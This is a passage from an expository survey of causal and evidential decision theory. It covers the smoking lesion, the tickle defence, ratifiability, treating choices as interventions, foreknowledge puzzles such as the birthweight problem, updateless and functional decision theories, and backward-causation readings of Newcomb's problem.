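The first bet is 9 dollars better whether or not P is true, so CDT recommends it. But if Alice takes the first bet, P is false and she loses a dollar, while if she takes the second, P is true and she wins a dollar. Ahmed thinks she should clearly take the second. Causalists reply that when the first bet loses a dollar, the second would have lost ten. This is harder to accept than the same reply in Newcomb's problem, because if Alice is right about determinism, nobody in her position ever takes the second bet and loses.

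Ahmed also attacks the complaint that a one-boxer could have done better in the same situation. In his Newcomb-Insurance problem, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds 100 dollars if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. After choosing, but before looking inside, the player bets on the prediction. A bet that it was right wins 25 dollars or loses 75, and a bet that it was wrong wins 75 or loses 25. CDT permits a player to take both boxes and then favours betting that the prediction was right. This nets 25 dollars whatever the prediction was, whereas taking only the opaque box and betting that the prediction was wrong would have netted 75 either way.

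Weirich answers that people directly control only the choice in front of them, so a principle about single choices need not apply to a sequence. EDT's sequence does no better by this standard. An evidentialist who trusts the predictor takes one box and bets that the prediction was right, which always nets 50 dollars less than taking both boxes and betting that it was wrong. But evidentialists never accepted the complaint, so the example is a problem only for causalists who rely on that complaint.

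### Frequencies and evidence

Eells stresses that an act is rational only relative to a body of information, and the probabilities in EDT reflect everything the chooser knows. A frequency in the population is therefore not enough by itself to give her an evidential reason to act. A customer who already knows about her own health and habits learns nothing more about her lifespan from buying a TIAA policy, so EDT gives her no reason to buy one in order to live longer.

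Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, calls the version of EDT that uses raw correlations "naive". Vassend describes more sophisticated versions as holding fixed the confounders, the variables that cause a misleading correlation between the act and the outcome.

The chooser also has to ask whether a study's figures apply to her. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, an essay from the discussion website LessWrong, points out that the study's subjects may not be representative of people who know about the study when they act. Smokers who had never heard of the lesion might be a poor guide for someone who is thinking about it as she decides whether to smoke.

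### The tickle defence

Many evidentialists use the chooser's knowledge of her own feelings to answer the smoking lesion. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the idea of a noticeable sensation that reveals the hidden cause. It has four steps:

1. The lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge to smoke.
2. People can tell whether they feel the urge.
3. Once a person knows whether she feels it, her smoking or abstaining is no further evidence about the lesion. The urge screens off the act from the lesion.
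4. Her risk of cancer is therefore the same given either act, and EDT recommends the one she enjoys more.

To see this in the earlier population of 1,000, suppose that 90% of people with the lesion feel the urge and 10% of the rest do. People smoke with probability 0.875 if they feel it and 0.125 if they don't. These figures reproduce the original smoking rates:

- with the lesion: 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8
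- without the lesion: 0.1 × 0.875 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.2

Sorting people by whether they feel the urge gives the following risks.

| | People | Have the lesion | Get cancer | Risk of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel the urge | 260 | 180 | 94 | 36.2% |
| Do not feel it | 740 | 20 | 46 | 6.2% |

Within each row, smokers and abstainers have the same risk. With smoking worth 10 and cancer −100, as before, EDT gives

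- with the urge: −26.2 for smoking and −36.2 for abstaining
- without the urge: 3.8 for smoking and −6.2 for abstaining

Smoking is better by 10 in both cases, the same margin as in CDT. Someone who notices the urge has received bad news, but abstaining after that will not make her any less likely to have the lesion.

Not every hidden cause produces a distinct sensation, so Eells generalised the defence. He assumed that a common cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act seem best. If she knows she has these beliefs and desires, the act gives her no further evidence about the cause, just as when she notices an urge. Eells called this knowledge a metatickle. He used the argument to defend the view that one should follow EDT and also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which looks contradictory at first.

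### Causes that escape notice

The second step of the defence is the most vulnerable, but the first has a gap too. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a gene that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. A person could then know her desires perfectly and still get news about the gene from what she does. Ahmed replied that her real options in that case are trying to smoke and not smoking. Trying is no evidence of the gene, so under EDT she should try. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts this reply in *Realistic Newcomb Problems*.

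Schwarz is more worried about people who do not know their own desires. An agent can always choose the act with the highest expected utility, given her actual beliefs and desires, without knowing what those are. Decision theory does not guarantee the self-knowledge that the tickle defence requires.

Even a little uncertainty can change EDT's advice. Suppose a woman in the example above is 80% sure that what she feels is the urge in question. Smoking would be further evidence that it is, and abstaining evidence that it isn't. Her risk of cancer is then 35.1% if she smokes and 17.1% if she abstains, so EDT recommends abstaining. It recommends smoking only if she is at least about 93% sure either that she has the urge or that she doesn't.

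Ahmed suggested that a person discovers her desire while deciding to smoke. Schwarz objects that the discovery comes too late. If she is already certain she will smoke, she has made up her mind, and the evidential value of abstaining is undefined because she gives it zero probability. If she is only fairly confident, smoking is still bad news.

Schwarz also gives a version of the case meant to survive the tickle defence. A gene causes cancer and separately causes a desire to smoke so strong that its carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone with the gene smokes. The chooser lacks the gene but doesn't know it. She likes smoking only slightly and badly wants to avoid cancer, though she can't tell by introspection how strong her desires are. If she abstains, she can be confident that she lacks the gene. Under EDT she should therefore abstain, while under CDT she should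 smoke. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the story is coherent, but if it is, EDT leads here to a verdict that nearly everyone would reject in the original case.

*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) quotes a more general reply to the defence from Lewis. Lewis agreed that a fully rational person who knows her own mind could never face a Newcomb problem, but he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Huttegger responds that every decision theory is demanding to use, and that a fair comparison is between the best version of each. To follow CDT, for instance, people must weigh every relevant hypothesis about causes. Huttegger's response is reasonable if the aim is to compare ideals, but it does not help the woman who is 80% sure about her urge.

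The lesion might instead affect how people reason. In Neal's altered story, it inclines them to follow CDT, and there is no craving to notice. One objection in the online discussion *The Smoking Lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* is that such cases are ill defined, because people with the lesion may be unable to carry out some strategies. This would be a good objection if the lesion made some reasoning impossible, but Neal's lesion only makes one rule more attractive. A follower of Eells would say that people can notice this attraction and take it into account. That requires much more self-knowledge than noticing a craving, and it is unclear whether the original correlation would hold among people who reasoned this way.

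### Ratifiability

Jeffrey proposed a different remedy in the 1983 second edition of his book. He separated deciding on an act from performing it, since something could always intervene between the two. A decision is ratifiable if, supposing one has made it, no other act has a higher expected utility than the one chosen. Vassend interprets this as another way of holding a confounder fixed, in this case the decision.

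With a 90% accurate predictor, the calculation for Newcomb's problem is

- having decided on one box: 900,000 dollars for taking one box and 901,000 for taking both
- having decided on both boxes: 100,000 dollars for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both

Only the decision to take both boxes is ratifiable. This assumes that the predictor foresaw the decision but had no further information about which act the player would perform. If the predictor can also foresee slips, a player who decides on one box but takes both will probably find the opaque box empty. One-boxing can then be ratifiable.

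Some problems have no ratifiable decision. Paul's choice about the psychopath button is one, since deciding either way makes the other act look better.

In *Decision*, Jeffrey went further and questioned whether Newcomb problems are decisions at all. Let p be the probability of the million given one-boxing, p′ its probability given two-boxing, and q the probability of one-boxing given that the million is there. These fix the odds that the player will take one box:

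P(one box) / P(both boxes) = q × p′ / ((1 − q) × p)

If p and q are both 0.9 and p′ is 0.1, the player must think it 50% likely that she will one-box. She cannot become more confident of either choice without changing one of the three figures. The standard problem avoids this by giving only p and p′. Jeffrey thought those two should stay fixed during deliberation when an act really promotes a state, but he doubted that they would in this case. He compared the player to a smoker who believes Fisher's genetic hypothesis and is asking about her own mind "how it is already made up". This reply protects EDT from the counterexample but doesn't tell the player which boxes to take.

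### Thinking for longer

Eells and Jeffrey both expected the evidence from an act to disappear by the end of deliberation. Brian Skyrms tested this by modelling deliberation as a gradual process. If G is the gap between the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing, EDT favours two-boxing only when 1,000,000 × G is less than 1,000, that is, when G is below 0.001.

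In Skyrms's model, the player becomes steadily more confident that she will choose whichever act currently looks better. The gap, G, shrinks towards zero as she approaches certainty about either act. Suppose G is 0.8 when she is undecided. One-boxing looks better, so she leans towards it, and G shrinks until it reaches 0.001, where the two acts are equally good and she stops. If G is proportional to P(one box) × P(both boxes), she is then about 99.97% sure that she will take one box. Skyrms wrote that such a player is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She becomes certain of two-boxing only if she was almost certain of it to begin with.

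Huttegger instead assumes that the gap keeps shrinking as the player learns about her own attitudes, however confident she is of either act, and that it does not reopen once it has closed. A tie between the acts is no reason to stop thinking, because any remaining gap means she might still learn something relevant. The player may lean towards one box at first, but she moves back towards taking both once G falls below 0.001 and finally becomes certain that she will, so EDT then agrees with CDT.

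Huttegger's model depends on a condition he calls integrity. A person acts with integrity if her choice comes purely from her beliefs, her values and a decision rule she accepts as correct. He says that deliberation may fail to close the gap if she believes the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can discover herself. He doesn't consider this belief irrational, though he thinks it leaves her less than fully effective as an agent. The model therefore shows that Eells's conclusion can follow from a plausible process of deliberation, but not that the process will finish in the case that most interests one-boxers, where the predictor knows things about the player that she doesn't.

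### Why most evidentialists take one box

Once an agent knows whether she has the urge to smoke, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, because the lesion affects smoking only through the urge. In Newcomb's problem, a fact she knew by introspection could screen off her choice from the prediction in the same way only if it included all the information the predictor used.

Suppose each player notices an early leaning towards one choice, and 80% of players follow theirs. A predictor who detects only the leaning is right 80% of the time. But a player who notices a leaning towards one box already knows that the million is there, so under EDT she should take both boxes. Now suppose the predictor can also foresee changes of mind, and predicts correctly for 90% of players, whichever way they lean and whichever choice they make. Even when a player knows her leaning, her choice is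 still evidence about whether the million is there, so under EDT she should take one box.

Schwarz describes an experiment in which the prediction does not depend on analysing the player. A subject takes a pill that stops her from forming memories for a few minutes. The experimenter then offers her an opaque box and a transparent one holding 10 dollars, with the winnings going to charity. He tells her that she took the same pill and faced the same choice yesterday, and that the opaque box holds 1,000 dollars today only if she took just the opaque box yesterday. Schwarz thinks many people could reasonably be more than 80% confident that they chose the same way on both days. Anything the subject notices about her motives today was probably there yesterday as well, and yesterday's choice also reflects whatever she failed to notice. Her choice today is therefore still evidence about what the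 box holds, even after she has examined her own mind.

The standard evidentialist position is therefore to smoke in the lesion case and take one box in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed defends this position. He thinks the only realistic Newcomb problems are versions of the Prisoners' Dilemma, in which EDT recommends cooperating with someone who thinks the same way, and he does not regard that advice as obviously wrong.

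### Is the difference principled?

In both cases, evidentialists ask whether the act would still be news about the outcome, given everything the chooser knows. Smoking would not be news to a smoker who has already noticed her urge, but a player's choice would be news if the predictor is good. This distinction is principled, but it commits evidentialists to saying that a smoker with no noticeable urge should abstain.

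*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* accepts this consequence. Its author imagines a perfectly accurate predictor saying that everyone who presses button A has a gene for living to 100, and everyone who presses button B has a gene that typically kills by 40. The author would press A, even at great expense, and regards this as the same choice as one-boxing. The essay also rejects the tickle defence for the standard medical case. Few other people would try to choose their genes this way, but an evidentialist who one-boxes needs a reason to refuse when the evidence is as strong as in Newcomb's problem.

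Causalists think the evidentialist smoker gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Smoking in the story does not cause cancer, whether or not the smoker has noticed an urge. Yet under EDT she should abstain when she is 80% sure of the urge and smoke when she is 95% sure. Neal's complaint that EDT requires people to pay for useless information applies here too. If she has no idea whether she feels the urge, abstaining is worth −7.65 to her, but finding out and then smoking is worth −4. Under EDT, she should therefore pay up to 3.65 to find out, although she will smoke whatever she learns.

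Vassend adds that sophisticated EDT succeeds only by imitating causal reasoning, since the variables it holds fixed are the ones a causalist would pick out as confounders. An evidentialist can answer that she uses everything she knows rather than picking out variables, and that her advice matches the causalist's when some of that knowledge happens to screen off the act. But on this view, her advice can change when she learns something about herself, even though the act would still have the same effects.

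## Whether a choice is an intervention

Writing CDT's formula with do(A) treats a choice as an intervention. If choices are interventions, they give no evidence about the usual causes of the act, and EDT's formula should give the same advice as CDT's. Some philosophers have therefore argued that defenders of CDT and EDT disagree about what choosing is rather than about what makes a choice rational.

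### Graph surgery

A causal graph comes with a probability for each variable given its parents, which are the variables with arrows into it. Multiplying these together gives the probability of any complete combination of values. For the smoking lesion, where L is the lesion, S is smoking and C is cancer,

P(L, S, C) = P(L) × P(S | L) × P(C | L)

The do-operator, which comes from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, performs a kind of surgery on the graph. To calculate the effect of do(S = smoke), one deletes the arrow from the lesion to smoking and sets S to "smoke". In the formula, the factor P(S | L) disappears and the others stay as they were:

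P(L, C | do(S = smoke)) = P(L) × P(C | L)

Keeping P(C | L) unchanged assumes that making someone smoke does not alter how lesions cause cancer. A randomised trial makes this intervention in practice, because chance rather than the lesion determines who smokes.

In the earlier population of 1,000, seeing that a person smokes raises the probability of a lesion from 20% to 50%, which is why smokers have a higher risk of cancer. Under do(S = smoke), the probability of a lesion stays at 20%, and the risk of cancer stays at the population's 14%. The lesion's effect on cancer is unchanged, but smoking no longer provides information about who has the lesion.

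One can also leave the original arrows in place and add the intervention to the graph as a further cause of smoking:

```
intervention  →  smoking  ←  lesion  →  cancer
```

Here an assumption called the Causal Markov Condition replaces the surgery. It implies that two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they share a common cause, or we already know the value of something they both affect. None of these holds for the intervention and the lesion, as long as the chooser does not yet know whether she will smoke. Intervening to smoke is therefore not evidence of a lesion, even though smoking itself is.

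### One rule for both camps

Clark Glymour and Christopher Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), used these graphs to reinterpret the dispute. They suggested that evidentialists and causalists can both follow Jeffrey's rule of choosing the option with the highest conditional expected utility, and that they differ only in that evidentialists condition on the act and causalists condition on an intervention to bring it about.

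Suppose a player in Newcomb's problem initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is there. Taking one box would be evidence for the million, but an intervention to take one box would not, because it is independent of whatever the predictor examined. If the player intervenes, one-boxing is worth 500,000 dollars and two-boxing is worth 501,000, so two-boxing is better, as causalists hold.

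Reuben Stern's *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* (2026) explains the appeal of treating options as interventions. Causalists normally have to say that a player should take both boxes even though she expects to end up richer if she takes one. If her options are interventions, she expects to end up richer by intervening to take both, so causalists can keep the truism that people should choose whatever they expect to leave them better off. Hitchcock also adopts the proposal in *Conditioning, Intervening, and Decision* (2016). He thinks "What should I do?" is vague, and that CDT correctly answers the more precise question of which act would have the highest expected payoff if the chooser intervened to set it.

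This may not count as Jeffrey's rule, which conditions only on events with positive probability. On Stern's reading in *The Chances of Choices*, Glymour and Meek treat every intervention as merely hypothetical and give it a probability of zero. Stern thinks supposing such an event is closer to the counterfactual reasoning of CDT. He says the same about P(outcome | do(act)), which he thinks only looks like a conditional probability. Huber argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that one can treat probabilities after an intervention as conditional probabilities of a certain kind. Stern avoids the difficulty by giving interventions ordinary, positive chances.

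A more serious problem is that the player knows how good the predictor is. The predictor could not have foreseen an intervention, and nothing suggests that she is an exception to its record, so she can be confident that she is not intervening. Stern replies on behalf of the two-boxer that only interventions are genuine choices, and that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this view, she should still choose on the assumption that she is intervening.

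To justify two-boxing, the player has to completely ignore the possibility that she is not intervening. Suppose she allows a small probability, q, that her choice is an ordinary one, which the predictor gets right 90% of the time. If neither choice is evidence about whether she is intervening, the probability of the million is higher by 0.8 × q given one-boxing than given two-boxing. EDT favours two-boxing only when that difference is below 0.001, so q must be below 0.125%. Even a player who is 99.8% sure that she is intervening should take one box if she counts the remaining 0.2%. The argument for two-boxing therefore depends on the claim that only interventions matter, because evidence that she is probably intervening would not be enough.

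### Whether people can intervene

Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, thinks the word "intervention" makes this proposal look more natural than it is. Anyone with a real choice can intervene in the everyday sense, but an intervention in the technical sense requires a cause of the act that is independent of the act's other causes in the graph, and such a cause may not exist.

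A predictor might make mistakes because the player's earlier state doesn't fully determine her choice, or because it does but the predictor sees only imperfect signs of that state. In the second case, her choice has no independent cause, so nothing in the situation counts as an intervention on it. Yet she still considers her options and picks one. Schwarz says that she lacks only a strong, libertarian kind of free will, which may not be a coherent idea. He adds that almost nobody thinks robots have it, although robots face decisions too.

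Independent causes would not necessarily help. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in the player's muscles sometimes make her take one box. These fluctuations would be interventions in the technical sense, because they are independent of her earlier state. But she cannot control them, and they do not respond to her beliefs or desires, so the likely payoff of such a muscle twitch is a poor guide to what she should decide.

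An interventionist can reply that a choice needs to be independent only of the other factors in the graph, not of everything in the past. But in Newcomb's problem, the graph has to include the player's earlier state to explain why the predictor succeeds. If that state includes the beliefs and values on which she bases her choice, a choice independent of it is hard to recognise as hers.

### Uncertain chances

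Even a chooser who can intervene may get misleading evidence from doing so. Stern illustrates the problem with two meteorologists, one of whom is right about the weather in both New Orleans and Shanghai. The pessimist gives rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai an 80% chance each, the optimist gives each a 40% chance, and both treat the two events as independent. Someone who trusts the forecasters equally should start 60% confident of bad air in Shanghai. If she then sees rain in New Orleans, the pessimist becomes twice as likely as the optimist to be right, and her confidence should rise to about 67%. The rain has no causal connection with the air in Shanghai, but it is evidence about which forecaster to believe.

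Schwarz shows how the same thing can happen with a choice. A smoker divides her confidence equally between two hypotheses. According to the gloomy one, there is a 90% chance that she will intervene to smoke and a 90% chance that she will get cancer. According to the cheerful one, both chances are 10%. Smoking does not affect cancer under either hypothesis, but her credences come out as follows:

- if she intervenes to smoke, the gloomy hypothesis becomes 90% likely, and her risk of cancer is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%
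- if she does not, the gloomy hypothesis becomes 10% likely, and her risk is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

Someone who followed Glymour and Meek's rule would avoid smoking because of a correlation that involves no causal influence, which is the mistake the rule was meant to prevent.

In 2017 Stern proposed keeping the hypotheses separate and weighting each by the chooser's unconditional credence:

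U(A) = Σ P(K) × Σ P(O | do(A), K) × u(O)

Here each K is a causal model and each O is an outcome. The smoker's risk is then 50% whatever she does. But this is Lewis's formula with causal models as the dependency hypotheses, and Schwarz argues that it makes interventions redundant. In Newcomb's problem, the million can be certain to be in the box in one model and certain to be absent in another. Within each model, taking both boxes pays 1,000 dollars more, even if one conditions on the ordinary act instead of an intervention. Causal models remain useful on this approach, but the two camps no longer share a rule.

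Stern later proposed keeping the shared rule but narrowing what counts as a genuine choice. Smoking was evidence for the gloomy hypothesis only because the hypotheses assigned different chances to her smoking. If both had set that chance at 50%, her choice would have been no evidence about which was true. Stern therefore considers a condition he calls chance transparency, under which a choice is genuine only if the chooser is certain how likely she is to choose each option. He connects this with the view that people know what they are about to do without observing themselves.

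A stronger condition, chance indifference, requires every option to have the same chance of being chosen. This fits the idea that nothing should push a person towards one option before she decides. Stern admits that the condition may seem too strict, since upbringing, genes and personality incline people towards particular choices. Under this condition, a habitual smoker with a 90% chance of lighting the next cigarette would have no genuine choice about whether to light it.

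### The birthweight problem

Stern considers the stronger condition because chance transparency does not help when the chooser already knows something about the effects of her act. Philosophers call this foreknowledge and usually imagine it comes from an oracle or a crystal ball.

In the birthweight problem, a pregnant woman learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight, and she must decide whether to take up smoking. She would find smoking slightly unpleasant, but she knows that underweight babies do better if their mothers smoked, because an underweight baby whose mother did not smoke is more likely to have a dangerous genetic condition. Stern notes in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice* (2021) that low-birthweight babies of smokers do in fact have a lower death rate than those of nonsmokers.

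```
intervention  →  smoking  →  low birthweight  ←  genetic condition
```

Low birthweight is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Independent causes of the same effect become correlated once we know the effect has occurred. Stern gives the example of a woman with food poisoning who ate lunch and dinner at unconnected restaurants. If she learns her lunch was safe, she should become more suspicious of her dinner.

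In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 babies have the genetic condition and are underweight whether or not their mothers smoke. Of the other 900, 450 would be underweight if all the mothers smoked and 90 if none did.

| | Underweight babies | Of these, with the condition | Probability of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mothers smoke | 550 | 100 | 18% |
| All mothers abstain | 190 | 100 | 53% |

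Given the oracle's news, smoking is evidence that the baby does not have the condition. But 100 babies have the condition whether or not their mothers smoke. The probability of the condition falls only because smoking makes another 360 babies underweight.

EDT recommends smoking if the woman cares enough about the condition. Glymour and Meek's rule gives the same advice, because an intervention to smoke also causes low birthweight and so becomes correlated with the condition in the same way. CDT recommends abstaining, since nothing she does now can change her baby's genes. So treating the choice as an intervention is not enough to reproduce CDT's advice.

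Hitchcock extended the interventionist approach to foreknowledge by reordering the calculation, so that the chooser first supposes that she intervenes and only then takes into account what an oracle has told her. Stern likes the result in a case where smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle says that the chooser's lungs will blacken. Given that news, intervening to smoke makes cancer no more likely, so she may as well smoke. In the birthweight problem, however, Hitchcock's method also recommends smoking.

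Stern proposes treating the news as an intervention as well. The woman should deliberate as if something unconnected with her smoking or her baby's genes will make the baby underweight. This removes both arrows into low birthweight. The probability of the genetic condition then stays at 10% whether or not she smokes, so she should abstain.

Stern uses chance indifference to justify replacing what the oracle told her with the supposition that the baby will be underweight for unrelated reasons. If she starts with a 50% chance of smoking, then by the figures in the table, the oracle's news raises it to 550 in 740, or about 74%. Her options no longer have equal chances, so by this standard she no longer has a genuine choice. The supposition restores the 50% chance and makes her choice genuine again.

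### Whether foreknowledge is a new problem

Lewis thought decisions with foreknowledge were "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022) that they pose no new problem for CDT. In his view, some of the supposed counterexamples are harmless, some show a mistake in how people work out what an act would bring about, and the rest are old difficulties in a new form.

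A harmless case has the same structure as the birthweight problem. Santa has left two gifts, one for you and one for your sister. One holds a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker, and an oracle says that the gift you put it on will turn out to hold the toy. By Hitchcock's method, you are certain to get the toy if you put the sticker on your own gift and certain not to if you put it on your sister's. Under CDT, you first take the oracle's news into account and then consider what the sticker would change. If you were initially undecided and thought each gift equally likely to hold the toy, your chance of getting it is 50% wherever you put the sticker.

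Gallow compares this with a choice between two boxes that always hold equal amounts. Both contain 100 dollars if a predictor foresaw that you would take the left one, and 10 dollars if it foresaw that you would take the right one. Under EDT, it is worth paying up to 90 dollars to take the left box. A friend who could see inside would think you were wasting the money, since the other box holds the same amount. Someone who could see inside the gifts would think the same about paying to place the sticker. A causalist who accepts this reasoning about a predictor has no reason to reject it for an oracle. The same reasoning applies to the birthweight problem, because a doctor who knew the baby's genes would see no benefit in smoking, whatever the genes were.

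In another case, a bet on a fair coin costs 50 dollars and pays 150 if the coin lands heads, but an oracle says it will land tails. If CDT used the coin's 50% chance to work out what would happen, it would value the bet at 25 dollars and recommend a certain loss. Gallow replies that betting does not affect how the coin lands, so the chooser should hold the result fixed and decline the bet. This defends CDT in general, but not Lewis's version, which relies on chances in the way Gallow rejects.

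The old difficulties concern decisions in which the right choice under CDT depends on what the chooser expects to do. A pauper is about to go into battle, where he has a 90% chance of surviving with armour and a 10% chance without it. The armour would cost his life savings, which he values a tenth as much as his life. An oracle says that he will survive. If he is more than 20% confident that he will buy the armour, then under CDT he should buy it, since it is probably what saves him. If he is less confident, he should keep his money, since he probably survives without it. Gallow considers this a real defect in CDT but points out that it also arises without foreknowledge. Suppose a fairy godmother has predicted which of two cities someone will visit and left a cake there. Under CDT, that person should go to the city they think they are more likely to choose.

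Gallow also disagrees with Stern about the blackened lungs. Suppose that almost nothing except smoking blackens lungs. The smoker then knows that her lungs will blacken, but not that they will blacken *whatever she does*. If she smokes and dies of cancer, her choice caused her death. Stern's method treats the foretold outcome as fixed when it might depend on her choice. In Gallow's simplest example, a person can take either 1 dollar or 100 dollars, and an oracle says that she will soon be 100 dollars richer. If she holds that fixed, she will be 100 dollars richer even if she takes the 1 dollar, so Stern's method permits that choice.

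Stern answers that if the agent is certain the oracle's news is true because of the choice she is making, she should conclude that she has no genuine choice, and the standards of rationality do not apply. This answer avoids recommending the single dollar, but it leaves Stern with no advice for someone who should obviously take the hundred.

### Intervening on a decision rule

A chooser might also intervene on something other than the act. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give each ordinary variable in a graph a second variable for the mechanism that governs it. The mechanism behind a choice is the chooser's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to that rule:

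```
decision rule  →  choice  →  payoff

decision rule  →  prediction mechanism  →  prediction  →  payoff
```

If D is the choice, R the decision rule and U the payoff, the main theories evaluate an option in these ways:

- EDT: E(U | D, observations)
- CDT: E(U | do(D), observations)
- functional decision theory (FDT): E(U | do(R))

Conditioning on the choice provides information about the rule, and through the rule about the prediction. Intervening on the choice cuts the arrow from the rule to the choice, so it provides no such information. Intervening on the rule leaves its arrows to the choice and the prediction in place, so it changes both.

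MacDermott and colleagues call a theory updateless if it selects a whole rule without conditioning on what the chooser has observed. They apply six theories to Newcomb's problem, to a version with two transparent boxes, and to a Prisoner's Dilemma against an agent with identical source code. In the transparent version, the predictor adds the million only if the player would take just one box after seeing the million in it.

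| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Identical opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| FDT with observations | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT uses ordinary physical causation and treats the chooser as intervening, yet it recommends taking one box, because the intervention is on the rule that the predictor examined. The idea that choosing is intervening therefore supports two-boxing only if the chooser intervenes on the act and not on the rule behind it.

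A causalist does not have to accept that choices are interventions. Gallow agrees with Glymour and Meek that if people could intervene in the required sense, EDT's formula could match CDT's whenever they had no foreknowledge. But he believes that free choices have past causes from which others can predict them. He still favours taking both boxes, because doing so brings about more money. He thinks the dispute is still about what makes a choice rational. Stern, who wants to derive CDT's advice from the nature of choice, says that if his conditions on genuine choice prove too demanding, that could start a new argument against CDT's advice. Causal graphs make clear what follows from each account of choosing, but they do not show which account fits a player whose choice someone has already predicted.

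## Views on which the choice settles the prediction

CDT recommends taking both boxes only because it treats the prediction as fixed whatever the player does. Some philosophers agree that people should choose an act based on what depends on it, but hold that the prediction does depend on the choice in some sense, even though the prediction came first. If they are right, one-boxing is more like studying for an exam than like giving up cigarettes in the smoking lesion problem. These philosophers disagree with each other about what kind of dependence this is.

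### Backward causation

The simplest proposal is that the choice causes the earlier prediction:

```
choice  →  prediction  →  contents of opaque box
```

On this graph, taking one box is a way of getting the million, so CDT agrees with EDT.

The economist Scott Sumner defended a popular version of this idea in a 2016 post on Econlib, an economics website. Sumner would take both boxes if the predictor were a skilled psychologist who was right 99.999% of the time, because his choice would not affect the money in the boxes. If the predictor were right 100% of the time, he would take one box, because he thinks his choice would then cause the prediction.

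A predictor's perfect record alone cannot show that the choice settles the prediction, because a common cause could also make the two always match. If a gene completely determined how people choose, a predictor who tested for it would never be wrong, but the gene would cause both the choice and the prediction. Improving the test's accuracy from 99.999% to 100% would remove the last errors without giving the choice any influence over the past.

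Finding out which way the influence runs would require intervening on the choice and seeing whether the prediction changes. If a coin toss determined what the player takes after the predictor fills the boxes, the predictions should be right only half the time if the predictor relied on the player's earlier state, but as accurate as before if the choice causes the prediction. The standard story covers only the predictor's record with ordinary choices, so the result of this test can't be inferred from it. Nozick's version also discourages random choices, since, as Neal notes, the opaque box stays empty if the player randomises.

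In the comments on his post, Sumner conceded that the game is under-described until we know how the predictor works. He said he would take both boxes if the predictions were based on genes. His choice therefore depends more on the predictor's method than on its accuracy.

If the predictor cannot be wrong, nobody gets 1,001,000 dollars or nothing, so the dominance argument relies on comparisons with outcomes that never occur. That may be a reason to distrust dominance in this case, but it is not evidence that the choice causes the prediction. Neal sets perfect predictors aside because he doubts that they are possible, or that a player could be certain of facing one.

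Some academics have also defended backward causation. Schmidt argued in 1998 that a game with a highly accurate predictor is best seen as involving it, although Neal finds no influence on the past, in the ordinary sense, in Schmidt's own story. But the philosopher J. L. Mackie had concluded in 1977 that no conceivable situation satisfies everything Newcomb's story seems to require. Backward causation, for example, would explain the predictor's success but contradict the condition that the player can no longer affect what is in the box.

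Nozick said from the start that he would not consider influence backwards in time. A reader of Sumner's post quoted Nozick's condition that the player's decision is "not part of the explanation of why he made the prediction he made". One-boxing would be correct if the choice caused the prediction, but that is a different problem from Nozick's.

Sumner's own field has a good example of an effect that only seems to come before its cause. He claims that changes in the money supply usually affect prices before the changes happen, because investors can partly forecast them. Their forecasts move the prices, and they base those forecasts on evidence that already exists.

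### Causation from the chooser's point of view

Huw Price (2011) gives the choice a causal role without any signal to the past. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, he argues that we can understand causation only through its role in deliberation. On this view, one thing causes another for a person deciding what to do if she has to treat the first as a means to the second. If a correlation between her act and an outcome still holds given everything she knows as she deliberates, it counts as causal for her.

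```
for an observer:  choice  ←  player's earlier state  →  prediction

for the player:   choice  →  prediction
```

Price reaches this view through Lewis's account of chance. Lewis held that the chance of an event should guide people's credence that it will happen. Someone who knows that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, for example, should normally be 50% confident that it will. But Lewis made an exception for people with direct evidence of the outcome, such as a reliable crystal ball, who may trust that evidence instead of the chance.

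According to Price, this exception conflicts with Lewis's causal decision theory. In a variant of the earlier coin bet, which costs 50 dollars and pays 150 on heads, a reliable seer reports that *if you bet*, the coin is 99% likely to land tails. If you go by the seer, betting has an expected value of −48.50 dollars. Lewis would let a seer's report about the coin override the chances. A report about the coin *given that you bet* seems to warrant the same treatment, but declining the bet for that reason is evidentialist reasoning. Price regards Newcomb problems as cases of this kind, in which the special evidence is conditional on what the person does.

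The philosopher Ned Hall had suggested removing Lewis's exception by letting all evidence bear on the chances. If a crystal ball is reliable, then the coin's chance of heads was never an ordinary 50%. Price treats causation the same way. In a Newcomb problem, he says, causation is strange, and the player should not think of it as separate from the evidence. CDT and EDT then give the same advice, CDT in objective terms and EDT in subjective terms. Price recommends one box in the most "supernatural" versions of the problem and sides with causalists in more realistic ones.

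Price expects critics to call this a verbal trick, and the complaint has some merit. Nozick imagines a friend of the player who can see into the opaque box and already knows whether the million is there. The player's choice gives the friend no further evidence about the money, so on Price's view it has no causal bearing on the money for the friend, though it does for the player. Price can accept that causation varies in this way, since credences also differ from person to person. But the player wants as much money as possible, and calling the correlation causal does not answer the friend, who can see that the player would get more by taking both boxes.

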